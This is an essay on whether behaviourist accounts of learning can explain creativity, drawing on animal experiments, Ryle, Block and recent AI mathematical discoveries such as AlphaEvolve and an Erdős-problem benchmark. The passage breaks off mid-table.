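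Steady improvement wouldn't have refuted the theory of trial and error either, because the composer who guesses blindly but keeps every correct note gets steadily closer to his melody. Simonton proposes a broader and better test, using a large, representative sample of well-documented creative work. He says the theory would fail as a general account of exceptional creativity if highly creative people usually had their best ideas first.

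### Apes, pigeons and sudden solutions

Some solutions seem to arrive all at once, without a visible series of failures. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler described a famous example from his work with chimpanzees on Tenerife during the First World War. He hung a banana out of reach in a room with a wooden box. The chimpanzees jumped for the banana and missed. One of them, Sultan, began to pace, then stopped in front of the box, moved it towards the banana, climbed up and grabbed the fruit. This took about five minutes, but only a few seconds from when he stopped at the box. Köhler thought Sultan had seen how the box could solve the problem.

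Köhler's chimpanzees had come from the wild, so nobody knew what they had already learned. In 1945 Herbert Birch tested young chimpanzees that had little experience with sticks. Most of them failed to use a stick to rake in food. After three days of playing with sticks, they all solved the problem quickly.

Robert Epstein, who had worked with Skinner, controlled the earlier learning much more closely. *Skinner, Creativity, and the Problem of Spontaneous Behavior* (Epstein, 1991) describes an experiment that he and three colleagues had published in 1984. They taught pigeons to push a small box towards targets on the floor and, separately, to climb onto a fixed box and peck a toy banana overhead. They also gave the birds no food for jumping or flying at the banana when it was out of reach, so that the birds would stop trying.

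In the test, the banana was out of reach and the box was elsewhere in the chamber. No bird had ever pushed the box to the banana. At first each pigeon looked confused, stretching towards the banana and then turning to the box. After about a minute it suddenly began pushing the box towards the banana, looking up at the banana as it went. It stopped in the right place, climbed onto the box and pecked the banana.

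Birds that had not learned to push the box never pushed it, so they never solved the problem. In a later, more complicated version, a pigeon first had to fetch the box from behind a transparent door. After five kinds of training, it solved the problem in under four minutes.

Epstein explained the performance without attributing insight to the birds. The banana prompts one learned behaviour and the box another, so the bird hesitates between them. When stretching doesn't produce food, behaviour that used to work recurs. Each push then changes what the bird can see, until the box is under the banana. That sight is familiar from training, when climbing and pecking produced food, so the bird climbs.

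The pigeon experiment shows that an animal can solve a new problem suddenly by combining skills it learned separately. Sultan's performance alone therefore doesn't establish a special faculty of insight. The experiment is also good evidence for Koestler's claim that new solutions can come from joining separate skills, though it supports Skinner's view that the right training can bring this about. A cognitive scientist could still say that the pigeon represents where the box needs to go, because the experiment doesn't rule that out.

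The researchers made the search much easier, however, by choosing the birds' skills before the test. Three skills can occur in only six orders, whereas a person with a hundred relevant skills could choose and order three of them in 970,200 ways. Gutenberg had no trainer to teach him only the few skills that printing required.

### Where good variations come from

Epstein came to think that Skinner had left out half of the explanation. Selection can only keep or discard existing behaviour, so a theory of selection must also explain how new behaviour arises. Shaping a pigeon to turn in a full circle, for example, works only because the bird keeps happening to turn a little further than before. Epstein observed that random variations in English did not produce Skinner's *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*.

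When Skinner described how he had invented one of his recording instruments, he wrote only that "one day it occurred to me" to wind string around a spindle. He told Epstein in conversation that he was creative because as a boy he had found something interesting under every rock. Epstein asked whether other boys had gone with him and found things too, and Skinner said they had. When Epstein asked where those boys were now, Skinner grinned and said they were probably driving trucks.

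One behaviourist response is that reward can increase variety. In an experiment published in 1985, Suzanne Page and Allen Neuringer had pigeons make eight pecks on each trial, choosing freely between two keys, which allowed 256 possible sequences. In the most demanding condition, a pigeon got food only if its sequence differed from each of its last fifty. The pigeons learned to vary their pecking widely. When they got food equally often whatever they did, they became much more repetitive.

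Researchers have also increased novel behaviour in other settings by rewarding it. Karen Pryor and colleagues rewarded a porpoise with fish only for movements it had not made before, and in time it made some that its trainers had never seen. Elizabeth Goetz and Donald Baer found that young children built more varied shapes with blocks when a teacher praised each new shape.

These experiments add something important to Skinner's account by showing that past consequences can affect how much a person or animal varies its behaviour. But in the pigeon experiment, any sufficiently unusual sequence counted as a success. A composer needs an idea that is both new and good, and producing more variety doesn't help much if almost all of it is bad.

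In *Did Skinner Miss the Point about Teaching?*, Staddon (2006) makes the same objection as Epstein and illustrates it with a sheepdog. In 1818 the Scottish poet and shepherd James Hogg described how 700 lambs escaped onto a moor at midnight. At dawn he found his dog Sirrah guarding all of them in a ravine. Nobody had trained Sirrah to do this by rewarding small steps towards it. Hogg recalled that when Sirrah was learning to herd, the dog would deliberately try one thing after another until he found out what Hogg wanted.

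John Staddon anticipates the complaint that the story of Sirrah is only an anecdote, but his main argument doesn't depend on it. He points out that the things an animal tries are far from random, unlike genetic mutations, which are essentially independent of what the animal needs. Rewarding an animal can also enlarge the range of things it will try next. Staddon suggests that generalisation from similar situations and Pavlovian conditioning contribute to this range, though he says we know very little about what produced behaviour like Sirrah's.

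Darwin's theory was a great success even though he didn't know where variations came from, and Skinner could say this in defence of his own account. But evolution could waste nearly all of its variations because it had vast populations and hundreds of millions of years, which a composer doesn't have. Suppose that a blind search would need a million tries on average to solve some problem, and that an expert regularly solves such problems in a hundred. Each of the expert's tries is then 10,000 times more likely to succeed than a blind guess. Choosing the best of her hundred attempts doesn't explain that advantage, so we have to explain why she made those attempts and not others.

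A composer's or scientist's training may well explain why she comes up with good ideas more often than blind trial and error would allow. Skinner held that past experience and present surroundings make some words much more likely than others, and the same could be true of chords or hypotheses. But this would mean that her training had left her in a condition that makes good ideas much more likely even for problems she hasn't met, and a theory of selection doesn't explain how that condition has this effect. Critics are right that blind trial and error isn't enough in such cases, but they would need further evidence to show that an idea or a plan guides her.

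### Trials inside the head

Dennett's *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away* (1974) argued that behaviourists were right to value selection. Many people like selection because it is mechanical, but Dennett thought its more fundamental advantage was that it explains apparent purpose without assuming any to begin with. He saw no reason, however, why selection had to happen in the outside world. An animal could try out possible actions inside its head and perform only those that passed some inner test.

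Trying out an idea in the mind is quicker and safer than trying it out in the world. Wasserman quotes the philosopher Karl Popper's advice to let our theories "die in our stead". Watson's colleague rejected a guess about the nickel pan without testing it, and Keats seems to have done something similar when he abandoned half-written words. Similarly, in some AI systems one program proposes solutions and another tests them.

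The French poet Paul Valéry, whom Simonton quotes, said that "it takes two to invent anything", one to make up combinations and the other to choose. Skinner would have asked who does the choosing. Dennett answers that the chooser can itself be a product of earlier selection, through evolution and the person's own experience. It also needn't be as clever as the whole composer, since many people who can't write a good tune can recognise one.

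Explaining composition by trial, error and selection supports much of the behaviourist position. Nobody has to foresee the finished work, and past consequences help to explain why a composer prefers one continuation to another. Skinner had already said that a writer edits his own silent words. But the explanation also supports the critic, because it includes inner events that affect what appears on the page, including ideas that the composer rejects and nobody else ever hears.

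The inner test saves time only if an idea that passes it is more likely to work in reality, so whatever carries out the test must contain some information about the world, not just a habit of rejecting things. When the test lets someone reject an action because of its probable results, it uses a representation in the cognitive scientist's sense. The test doesn't have to be conscious, so Dennett's proposal supports Blanshard less than it supports the cognitive scientist.

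An inner test can also provide the partial feedback that the melody calculation depended on. Someone who has learned to hear that four bars are promising can keep them and work on the next four, even if no audience would applaud four bars alone. Training can therefore shorten a search by improving a composer's judgement as well as by suggesting better notes. How much it shortens the search depends on what the person knows. Edison still had to test his filaments by lighting them, because he didn't know enough to predict how long each would last.

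## Whether understanding is a disposition to behave

Suppose a composer on a train works out eight bars of a string quartet without humming, tapping or writing anything down. Skinner would say that she was behaving silently. A philosophical behaviourist would find it harder to describe what she was doing, because he holds that understanding harmony, or having an idea for a quartet, is a disposition to do things that other people could observe.

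Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, argued that explaining an action by the thoughts that came before it often rests on a mistake about what makes an action intelligent. Most people would explain a writer's work this way, saying that she had ideas and that these later guided her pen.

### Ryle's regress

Ryle called the mistake "the intellectualist legend". According to the legend, a person who does something intelligently first considers a suitable rule or principle and then acts on it, so a chef recites the recipe to himself before he cooks. Ryle objected that people can also consider principles intelligently or stupidly. If an action is intelligent only because an intelligent thought came before it, that thought needs another one before it, and so on without end, so nobody could ever start. Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, had already compared this to borrowing, where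 nobody could get a loan if nobody had any money.

To act on a principle, a person first has to choose one. A man about to swim out to someone drowning knows thousands of maxims, including recipes and rules of logic, and has to think of a relevant one. Then he has to apply it, and no general maxim covers every detail of the situation. Ryle imagined a good chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical tip he knows. The opponent could memorize them all and still play badly, because he wouldn't see which tip mattered or how to use it. Similarly, a music student can recite the rules of counterpoint and still write clumsy counterpoint.

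Ryle used a puzzle of Lewis Carroll's to illustrate the same problem in reasoning. A pupil accepts the premises of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher adds that if the premises are true, then so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts that too, but still can't see that the conclusion follows. He needs the ability to draw the conclusion, and accepting another statement doesn't give him that ability.

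Ryle therefore distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case, and treated knowing how as a set of dispositions. Reliable performance isn't enough to make something intelligent. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a trained seal does its tricks perfectly, but we don't call either intelligent. An intelligent performer is ready to notice and correct mistakes, improve on successes and learn from other people's examples.

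Ryle's best illustration is a clown who trips and tumbles just as clumsy people do, but on purpose, after much rehearsal, where the children can see him and without hurting himself. The audience admires the tumbling, not a second performance inside his head. A camera can't record his skill separately from his movements, and Ryle thought this was because a skill is a disposition, like brittleness, rather than an event.

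The regress shows that intelligent acts can't all get their intelligence from earlier intelligent acts, so a composer's good choices can't all be explained by earlier good choices in her head. She may still have planned her quartet, since Ryle accepted that people often plan before they act. The regress also stops if an inner process guides her but isn't itself an intelligent act of considering a principle. Dennett's proposal to divide a clever process into simpler and simpler ones stops the regress in this way. For example, a pianist's brain might contain a representation of the next bar that shapes her finger movements, although neither she nor anything inside her consults it.

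The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* objects that critics who describe the dispute in terms of inner representations beg the question against Ryle. The objection would be fair if their only reason for believing in representations were that intelligence seems to need them. But the rats pressed a lever less after the food it delivered had become unpleasant, which is separate evidence for representations.

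According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*, Jerry Fodor, a leading advocate of inner representations, admitted that he was "in trouble" if, as Ryle argued, it is a mistake to answer conceptual questions with mechanisms. Ryle may be right that we can't explain what we mean by calling the clown's tumbling clever by describing a mechanism. But a mechanism could still explain how the clown manages to do it, and the complaint about symphonies is mainly about how people manage to write them.

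### What the Thinker is doing

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle described silent thought as a trick that children learn after they can talk aloud, just as they learn to read aloud before they read silently. A boy who does a sum aloud or on paper can reason as carefully as one who does it in his head, so thinking does not have to be silent. Inner speech is not always thinking, since people can also babble silently. When the rhythm of a train set "Rule Britannia" running in Ryle's head, the other passengers heard the wheels but not the tune. He considered "in my head" a metaphor, because no music was actually playing inside his skull.

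Even if all this is true, we still don't know what the composer on the train was doing. Ryle came to think he had left the question unanswered. In *Ryle Remembered*, in the London Review of Books, Bernard Williams describes how Ryle kept returning in his late papers to Rodin's Thinker, a statue of a seated man with his chin on his hand. Williams thought *The Concept of Mind* had left little room for the Thinker's activity.

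In one of the late papers, Ryle's Thinker is composing a melody. Ryle says that he is probably humming notes, aloud, under his breath or in his head, and that he hums them "experimentally, suspiciously, cancellingly". He could have hummed the same notes "gramophonically", with his mind on something else. Another late paper, quoted in the online collection The Mind Is a Metaphor (2014), adds that what matters is what the Thinker is trying to do with his diagrams, such as find a proof, whether he draws them or only pictures them.

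Ryle's late account of composing is better because it separates composing a tune from having one stuck in one's head. But Williams found the late essays unconvincing and complained that they offered Ryle's mannerisms in place of a theory. The string of adverbs supports this complaint. If the notes are the same, something else must distinguish testing them from idly repeating them, and when a person is still and silent, it can't be her present behaviour.

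Ryle could say that the difference lies in what she is ready to do, such as write the phrase down or defend it against criticism. But suppose she could have written down four bars at three o'clock and eight by ten past. Her dispositions have changed, although nothing she saw or heard told her how the music should continue. Listing her dispositions at each moment doesn't explain how the first set changed into the second. The obvious explanation is that she imagined several continuations in between and rejected most of them.

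### Pain that nobody shows

A person can have a disposition without moving, so a motionless thinker doesn't refute philosophical behaviourism outright. A behaviourist can say that someone paralysed by curare is still disposed to speak and would do so if the drug wore off. In 1963 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam devised a harder case for behaviourists. He imagined "super-Spartans", who consider it so important not to show pain that they suppress every sign of it by an effort of will. In the most extreme version, they have stopped talking about pain altogether, but Putnam thought they would still feel it.

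The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why behaviourists find it harder to account for people who suppress their groans than for people who are paralysed. A behaviourist who defines pain as a disposition to groan can add "unless a drug has blocked the muscles" without mentioning the mind, but can't add "unless the person thinks that groaning is shameful", because that belief is another mental state.

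Stout, in *Behaviourism*, defends the view by comparing the super-Spartans to a sugar cube wrapped in cellophane. The cube won't dissolve in water, but it is still soluble, because it would dissolve if unwrapped. Likewise, the super-Spartans have a reason for keeping still, and they would scream if they no longer had it. Stout also discusses a surgical patient who is awake but has been given one drug that paralyses him and another that makes him forget the operation. Neither drug by itself removes the pain, so it would be strange if the two together did. Stout thinks a behaviourist can agree that the patient is in pain, because the patient would scream if he could.

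Stout doubts that someone who wouldn't show pain under any circumstances would be in pain. To call a pain unbearable is to say that the sufferer can't bear it quietly, and he suggests that pain just is the state that becomes unbearable in its extreme forms. This account of the word "unbearable" is plausible, but people bear mild pains quietly every day, and we don't usually decide whether they feel anything by asking how they would react to worse ones.

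Stout admits that Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers remain a major challenge to behaviourism. These imaginary creatures move about when young but put down roots as they grow older. Eventually they can't behave in any way, though they still watch the weather and have feelings and beliefs about it. Stout says behaviourists must show that this story makes no sense, which requires a convincing account of the mind. Strawson accepts that his examples beg the question, so the case does more to clarify what each side believes than to settle who is right.

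Stout's defence works better for understanding than for pain. If a mathematician who had sworn never to explain or use a certain proof broke her vow, and then couldn't explain a single step or spot an obvious error, we would conclude that she had never understood it. People show that they understand something by using it correctly in new cases, and it is hard to see how someone who couldn't do that even in ideal conditions could still understand it. Some disposition may therefore be necessary for understanding. But the composer on the train gets from the fourth bar to the eighth, and an unexercised disposition, such as the solubility of a wrapped sugar cube, involves no such progress.

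### Beliefs that depend on desires

When Stout says that the super-Spartans would scream if their reason lapsed, he is referring to something they believe or want. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach, both writing in 1957, thought such references were unavoidable. For example, you will take an umbrella only if you both believe that it may rain and want to stay dry. So we can't define either the belief or the desire by behaviour without mentioning the other.

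Understanding how a chord affects listeners also doesn't by itself dispose a composer to write a particular chord next. A dominant seventh chord leads most listeners to expect the home chord. A composer who understands this will write the home chord if she wants the music to come to rest, and a different chord if she wants to surprise people.

Many philosophers consider this circularity the most damaging objection to philosophical behaviourism. But as Schlosser (2020), in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, explains, functionalists seem to face it as well. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, meaning what typically brings it about, which other states it affects and what behaviour it leads to. Their definitions also mention other mental states. They avoid the circle by defining several states at once, with a method named after the British philosopher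 Frank Ramsey. Schlosser's simplified example for pain is roughly this:

> *S* is in pain if and only if there are inner states *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub> such that damage to the body tends to cause *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub> tends to cause wincing and moaning, *x*<sub>1</sub> tends to cause *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub>, and *S* is in *x*<sub>1</sub>.

Here *x*<sub>2</sub> is the desire to relieve the pain and *x*<sub>3</sub> is a belief about how to do it, but the definition doesn't use the words "desire" or "belief". A complete version would also give the causes and effects of *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub>, and would work like a pair of simultaneous equations. We can work out that *x* is 6 and *y* is 4 from *x* + *y* = 10 and *x* − *y* = 2 together, but not from either equation alone.

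Schlosser argues that behaviourists can use the same method. A glass is fragile because of its molecular structure, which philosophers call the causal basis of its fragility. Dispositions to behave presumably have causal bases inside the body, and a behaviourist can let *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub> stand for those. Schlosser thinks the main remaining difference is that functionalists allow inner states to represent things and behaviourists don't.

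This answers the charge of circularity, but to use it Ryle would have had to give up his view that explaining an action by a motive doesn't name its cause. The repaired definitions make sense only if inner states cause behaviour and affect one another. A behaviourist who adopts them has no reason left to deny that Newton's ideas were among the causes of what he wrote.

### Inner speech and imagined sound

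Schlosser repairs behaviourism but then rejects it for two other reasons, both about representation. The first is that people can intend to do something before they have any idea how. Someone may intend to learn the piano or move to another town before the intention disposes them to perform any particular kind of action. A composer who has just decided to write a symphony is in much the same position.

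But Ryle thought that most mental states show themselves in many different ways, and he never claimed that each goes with one kind of action. The composer who has decided on a symphony would say so if a friend asked, and might turn down a commission that would fill her year. So Schlosser's first argument isn't decisive. At this stage, however, the composer will mostly think about the symphony, and his second argument concerns thinking.

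Behaviourism recognises only dispositions and the behaviour that manifests them. Silently saying a sentence, or imagining the sound of a clarinet, happens at a particular time, so it isn't a disposition. Nobody else can see or hear it, so it isn't outward behaviour. Schlosser concludes that behaviourists cannot account for such events. Some recent philosophers who also reject representations say that imagining something re-enacts perceiving it. Schlosser replies that they still have to say what kind of event the re-enactment is, whereas functionalists say it is the occurrence of a representation.

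This argument succeeds against anyone who recognises only outward behaviour. It doesn't work against Skinner, who counted silent speech as behaviour. A behaviourist who already accepts causal bases inside the body could say that inner speech is an event in one of them, without agreeing that it represents anything.

That may not be enough to explain what the composer on the train does with her imagined sounds. She imagines the cello playing the tune, decides that it would be too heavy, and gives the tune to the viola. No cello has played, so something in her must stand for the sound she expects from it if that sound is to guide her choice. We would need experiments to find out how often real composers work like this and how often they write what their fingers are used to playing.

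### A table of every sensible conversation

A behaviourist also has to show that the right dispositions are sufficient for a mental state. The opposite of Putnam's super-Spartans is a perfect actor, who behaves exactly as if he were in pain but feels none. Stout replies that pretending makes sense only as part of a life in which the actor sometimes stops. If he never stopped, and had no disposition to stop, the behaviour would be his way of life and no longer a pretence. This reply is reasonable for actors, but it doesn't apply to a machine that the American philosopher Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), because the machine has no hidden life and isn't pretending.

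Block considered the view that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types to it. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour and store them in a table. When a judge types the first sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the second sentence of that conversation. After the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three sentences so far and prints the fourth, and so on until the hour ends.

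Every reply makes sense, because a programmer has already checked the whole conversation. The machine can discuss gravitation or Shakespeare without working out anything about either. If the judge asks for a new sonnet, the machine will print one that a programmer composed. Block concluded that the machine isn't intelligent, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, raises a related problem about meaning.

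Nobody could build Block's machine. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and conversations of 1,000 words, the number of possible sequences is

50,000<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 10<sup>4,699</sup>

The observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Even if we could store one sequence on each atom, we would not have enough atoms to store every 18-word sequence.

Nearly all of these sequences are gibberish, so the table could leave them out. Suppose only two words, on average, would make sense at each point. The table also needs only one good reply to each thing the judge might say, so the machine's own words don't add to the number of entries. If the judge types half the words, that leaves two choices at each of 500 places.

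| What the table covers | Approximate number of entries |
|---|---|
| Every sequence of 1,000 words | 10<sup>4,699</sup> |
| Two sensible words at each of 1,000 places | 10<sup>301</sup> |
| Two sensible words at each of the judge's 500 places | 10<sup>150</sup> |

Even the smallest of these tables would need about 10<sup>70</sup> entries for every atom in the observable universe.

### Whether an impossible machine can refute a theory

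A physically impossible machine can be a counterexample to the behaviourist claim that understanding *is* a disposition to respond correctly, because a claim about what something is has to hold in imaginary cases as well as real ones. For example, if someone defined gold as anything that looks, weighs and feels like gold, we could reject the definition by describing a perfect imitation made of something else, even if nobody could manufacture it.

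The refutation works only if we are right that Block's machine wouldn't understand anything, and we may not be good at judging that. Most of us probably picture a large filing cabinet and decide that it couldn't understand anything. But a device that could find one entry among 10<sup>150</sup> quickly enough to keep up a conversation would be unlike anything we have experience of.

A follower of Ryle could also say that the machine doesn't meet Ryle's standard, because an intelligent performer has to notice mistakes and learn from them. If the judge comes back the next day and mentions the previous conversation, the machine will have nothing to say. Block could reply by adding conversations that last for days and include apologies and corrections. The machine would then print "Sorry, I was wrong about that" at the right moment without having noticed a mistake. If the printed apology satisfies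 Ryle's follower, he has to accept the machine as intelligent. If he insists that the machine must notice the mistake, he is asking for more than the right outward behaviour. I think most people would insist on this too, and that is the main reason to accept Block's conclusion.

A more modest behaviourist might say only that good performance is good evidence of understanding. Block's machine doesn't threaten this claim, because no such machine can exist. The table's size even supports the claim, because no brain could hold it. A person who gives sensible answers to questions nobody could have foreseen must therefore be working them out from something much more compact, rather than looking them up. Miller and Chomsky's calculation about word sequences supports the same inference.

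In *Behaviorism Re-Refuted*, McGinn compares behaviour to starlight. Light may be the only evidence we have about a distant star, but nobody concludes that the star is a pattern of light. He adds that brain recordings might one day tell us more about people's minds than their behaviour does. It is sensible to treat an examination result or a finished proof in the same way, as evidence of understanding. But the comparison doesn't answer Ryle, who argued from what we mean by words such as "clever" and not from what we can observe.

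How good correct answers are as evidence of understanding depends on the questions. A student can memorise the answers to 200 past examination questions, so an examiner who reuses them learns little. There are also many intermediate cases between memorising answers and understanding. Suppose one student has learned a rule for finding the length of a planet's year from its distance to the sun, and another understands how the sun's gravity produces that rule. Both will give the right answer for every planet in the solar system, including any that astronomers have yet to discover.

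Suppose both students are then asked how long a year lasts on a planet that is as far from its star as the earth is from the sun, when the star has four times the sun's mass. The first student applies the rule and says that the planet's year is as long as ours. The second realises that the stronger pull makes the planet move twice as fast, and correctly says six months. Until someone thinks of a question like this, their answers are the same, and we would need other evidence, such as their rough working, to tell which of them understands gravitation.

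## What AI systems have composed and discovered, and how they were trained

AI systems have begun to answer questions in mathematics that nobody had answered before, so their developers can't have taught them the answers. Yet the developers trained them largely by prediction and reward, which looks a good deal like the learning that critics of behaviourism thought could never lead to a theory or a symphony. These three claims can't all be true:

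1. Nothing made only of learned responses can produce achievements.
2. Current AI systems are made only of learned responses.
3. Current AI systems produce achievements.

Critics such as Blanshard and Koestler believed something close to the claim that learned responses aren't enough for composition or discovery. Skinner would have denied this, and he could now cite AI systems as evidence. A cognitive scientist can keep the claim by denying that AI systems consist only of learned responses, since training may have given them representations that guide what they write. The remaining way to keep it is to deny that AI systems are creative at all, however good their output looks, as the creativity researcher Mark Runco (2025) does in *Review of "The Hard Problems of AI"*.

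How an AI system was trained does not establish that it is only a collection of learned responses. Its developers may have used nothing except prediction and reward, but a history of rewards could produce something that plans, just as schooling can produce a person who plans. To count as a collection of learned responses, the system must also work without anything that deserves to be called an idea or a plan.

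### Learning from prediction and from reward

Language models first learn by prediction, which adjusts their numerical parameters, or weights, to make the correct next word more probable. Many developers then add reinforcement learning. The model produces a response, a test or a human rater scores it, and the training program makes high-scoring responses more probable. The basic method is the policy-gradient rule:

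new *θ* = old *θ* + *η* × *R* × ∇<sub>*θ*</sub> log *π*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*y* | *x*)

Here *θ* is the weights, *x* is the question and *y* is the model's response. *π*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the model's probability of giving that response, *R* is the reward and *η* is the step size. The symbol ∇ is the gradient, which shows how much each weight would have to change to make the response more probable.

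Suppose a model can give only two responses, A and B, and has a score for each. It converts the scores into probabilities like this:

probability of A = *e*<sup>score of A</sup> / (*e*<sup>score of A</sup> + *e*<sup>score of B</sup>)

Both scores start at 0, so each response has a probability of 0.50. The model happens to give A and gets a reward of 1. For these formulas, the gradient is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 for A's score and −0.50 for B's. With a step size of 1, the scores become 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of A rises to

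*e*<sup>0.5</sup> / (*e*<sup>0.5</sup> + *e*<sup>−0.5</sup>) ≈ 0.73

If the model gives A again and gets the same reward, the probability rises to about 0.82. This is very close to the law of effect, and the change is gradual, as it was for Thorndike's cats.

Thorndike also thought that bad outcomes weaken responses. In the rule above, a response with a reward of 0 doesn't change the weights. Developers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from *R* so that a below-average response becomes less likely. With a baseline of 0.5 in the example, the probability of A rises to 0.62 whether the model gives A and gets a reward of 1 or gives B and gets a reward of 0.

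Prediction differs from the law of effect, even though the arithmetic can be identical. If A had been the next word in a text, a prediction step of the same size would also have raised its probability from 0.50 to 0.73. But the text supplies the right word even if the model would never have produced it, whereas a response can be rewarded only after the model produces it. A model with random weights would practically never type a valid proof, so there would be almost nothing to reward. Learning to predict human writing gives the model a stock of likely moves, and so helps with the problem Epstein raised about where new behaviour comes from.

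The update differs from the law of effect in what it changes. Thorndike thought that a connection between one situation and one response grew stronger. A language model uses the same weights for every question, so rewarding one answer can alter its answers to others. In a simple example, a model is given two questions, each with possible answers A and B. Its preference for A on either question is the sum of a weight used only for that question and a weight used for both, and the probability of A is 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−preference</sup>). All the weights start at 0. A reward of 1 for answering A to one question adds 0.5 to that question's own weight and 0.5 to the shared one. The probability of A rises from 0.50 to 0.73 on that question and from 0.50 to 0.62 on the other, which the model has not yet been asked.

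A behaviourist would call this generalisation, and rats do it too when they press a lever for a light slightly different from the one used in training. But in a network, what spreads from one question to another, and how far, depends on which weights the two questions share and how the network uses them. Earlier training determined that, and we can't work it out from the questions alone. Chomsky asked what made two sentences similar for a learner. For a network, the answer lies in its internal organisation.

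Developers usually stop changing a model's weights after training. When the model then works on a problem for fifteen hours, no reward strengthens its behaviour during that time. Each line it writes, including its records of failed attempts, becomes part of what it responds to next. In this respect it is much like Skinner's writer, who responds to his own words.

### Programs that breed programs

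Google DeepMind built an AI system, described in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), that carries out trial, error and selection almost literally. A user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and code that scores any program put in its place. The system picks a stored program, shows it to a language model together with some other successful programs and their scores, and asks for an improvement. It then runs and scores the altered program and stores the result for later rounds. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a longer account of the system's use in mathematics, calls the language model's edits mutations and the scoring code a fitness function.

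The best-known result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices, which are grids of numbers, with 48 multiplications, using complex numbers. The method taught in schools takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice multiplies four-by-four matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. For 56 years nobody found a method with fewer that worked for ordinary numbers and could also be repeated on larger matrices.

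The reduction from 49 multiplications to 48 compounds when the method is repeated for larger matrices. A matrix with 1,024 rows and columns needs five rounds, so the count falls from 49<sup>5</sup>, about 282 million, to 48<sup>5</sup>, about 255 million, or roughly 10 per cent fewer.

Anyone can confirm that the method works by multiplying out the algebra. Other researchers have since improved it. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version with 48 multiplications and 204 simpler operations that works in any number system that allows division by two, so it no longer needs complex numbers.

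AlphaEvolve rewrote a standard search program over 15 successive changes, and the rewritten program found the 48 products. The changes included adding random noise, so that the search would explore more widely, and a penalty that pulled the numbers towards whole and half values. People had helped with the penalty by asking the language model for solutions close to whole numbers.

Novikov and colleagues also tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent, always starting from something simple or random. The improvements varied widely in size. In eleven dimensions, it arranged 593 spheres to touch a central one; the previous record was 592. On a problem Paul Erdős posed about overlapping sets, it lowered the best known bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

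Researchers were still getting results this way in August 2026. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) is about *ω*, the exponent that describes how fast the work of multiplying matrices must grow with their size. AlphaEvolve repeatedly rewrote a program that takes about five hours to calculate an upper limit for *ω*, and the limit fell. The researchers recalculated the limit in exact fractions to rule out rounding errors as the cause of the improvement.

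### How much the language model contributes

If AlphaEvolve worked almost as well with random edits in place of its language model, that would be strong evidence for blind variation, but nobody has reported that experiment. Novikov and colleagues did compare the full system with weaker versions on the matrix problem. One version used only a small language model, another got no background information about the problem, and another always went back to the original program, so it could not build on earlier successes. All of them did worse, but it is hard to say by how much because the results appear only as curves averaged over three runs.

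FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, needed millions of suggestions from its language model and did not benefit from larger models. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands and does better with stronger models. Better guesses may explain part of the difference, but the two systems also differ in several other ways, including how much of a program they can change.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar system that anyone can download. With a fairly small open model, the system slightly beat AlphaEvolve's results on two problems about packing circles into a square, but did worse on one about packing circles into a rectangle and two about packing hexagons. With Google's Gemini models, it matched AlphaEvolve on the rectangle problem and nearly matched it on packing 11 hexagons, but closed only about a sixth of the gap on packing 12. So a stronger model seems to help on some problems and hardly at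 all on others.

This is roughly what we would expect from the earlier calculations about search. Even mediocre guesses add up when the scoring code rewards every small improvement, but the quality of the guesses matters more when it doesn't. Skinner was right that nobody has to foresee the result, since no one at Google knew how to multiply the matrices in 48 steps. But the variations were far from blind, because they came from a model that had learned from an enormous amount of human programming and mathematics.

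### Erdős problems and the danger of copying

Repeating an answer from training text is not an achievement in the sense used here. An OpenAI manager mistook retrieved answers for new ones in October 2025, when announcing that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website cataloguing these problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers, a literature search that was useful to Bloom.

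Bloom then helped to make a much stricter test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 conjectures chosen from 652 problems that were open in August 2026. Bloom picked those he considered most interesting and difficult, and included only conjectures whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it has an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 and earlier.

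Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results, from September. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, ran five models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. It disproved one conjecture with a counterexample after 15 hours, for $218, and proved another after 16 hours, for $247. The other four models solved none.

Epoch AI then gave the same model more money and more attempts, outside the rules of the test:

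| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
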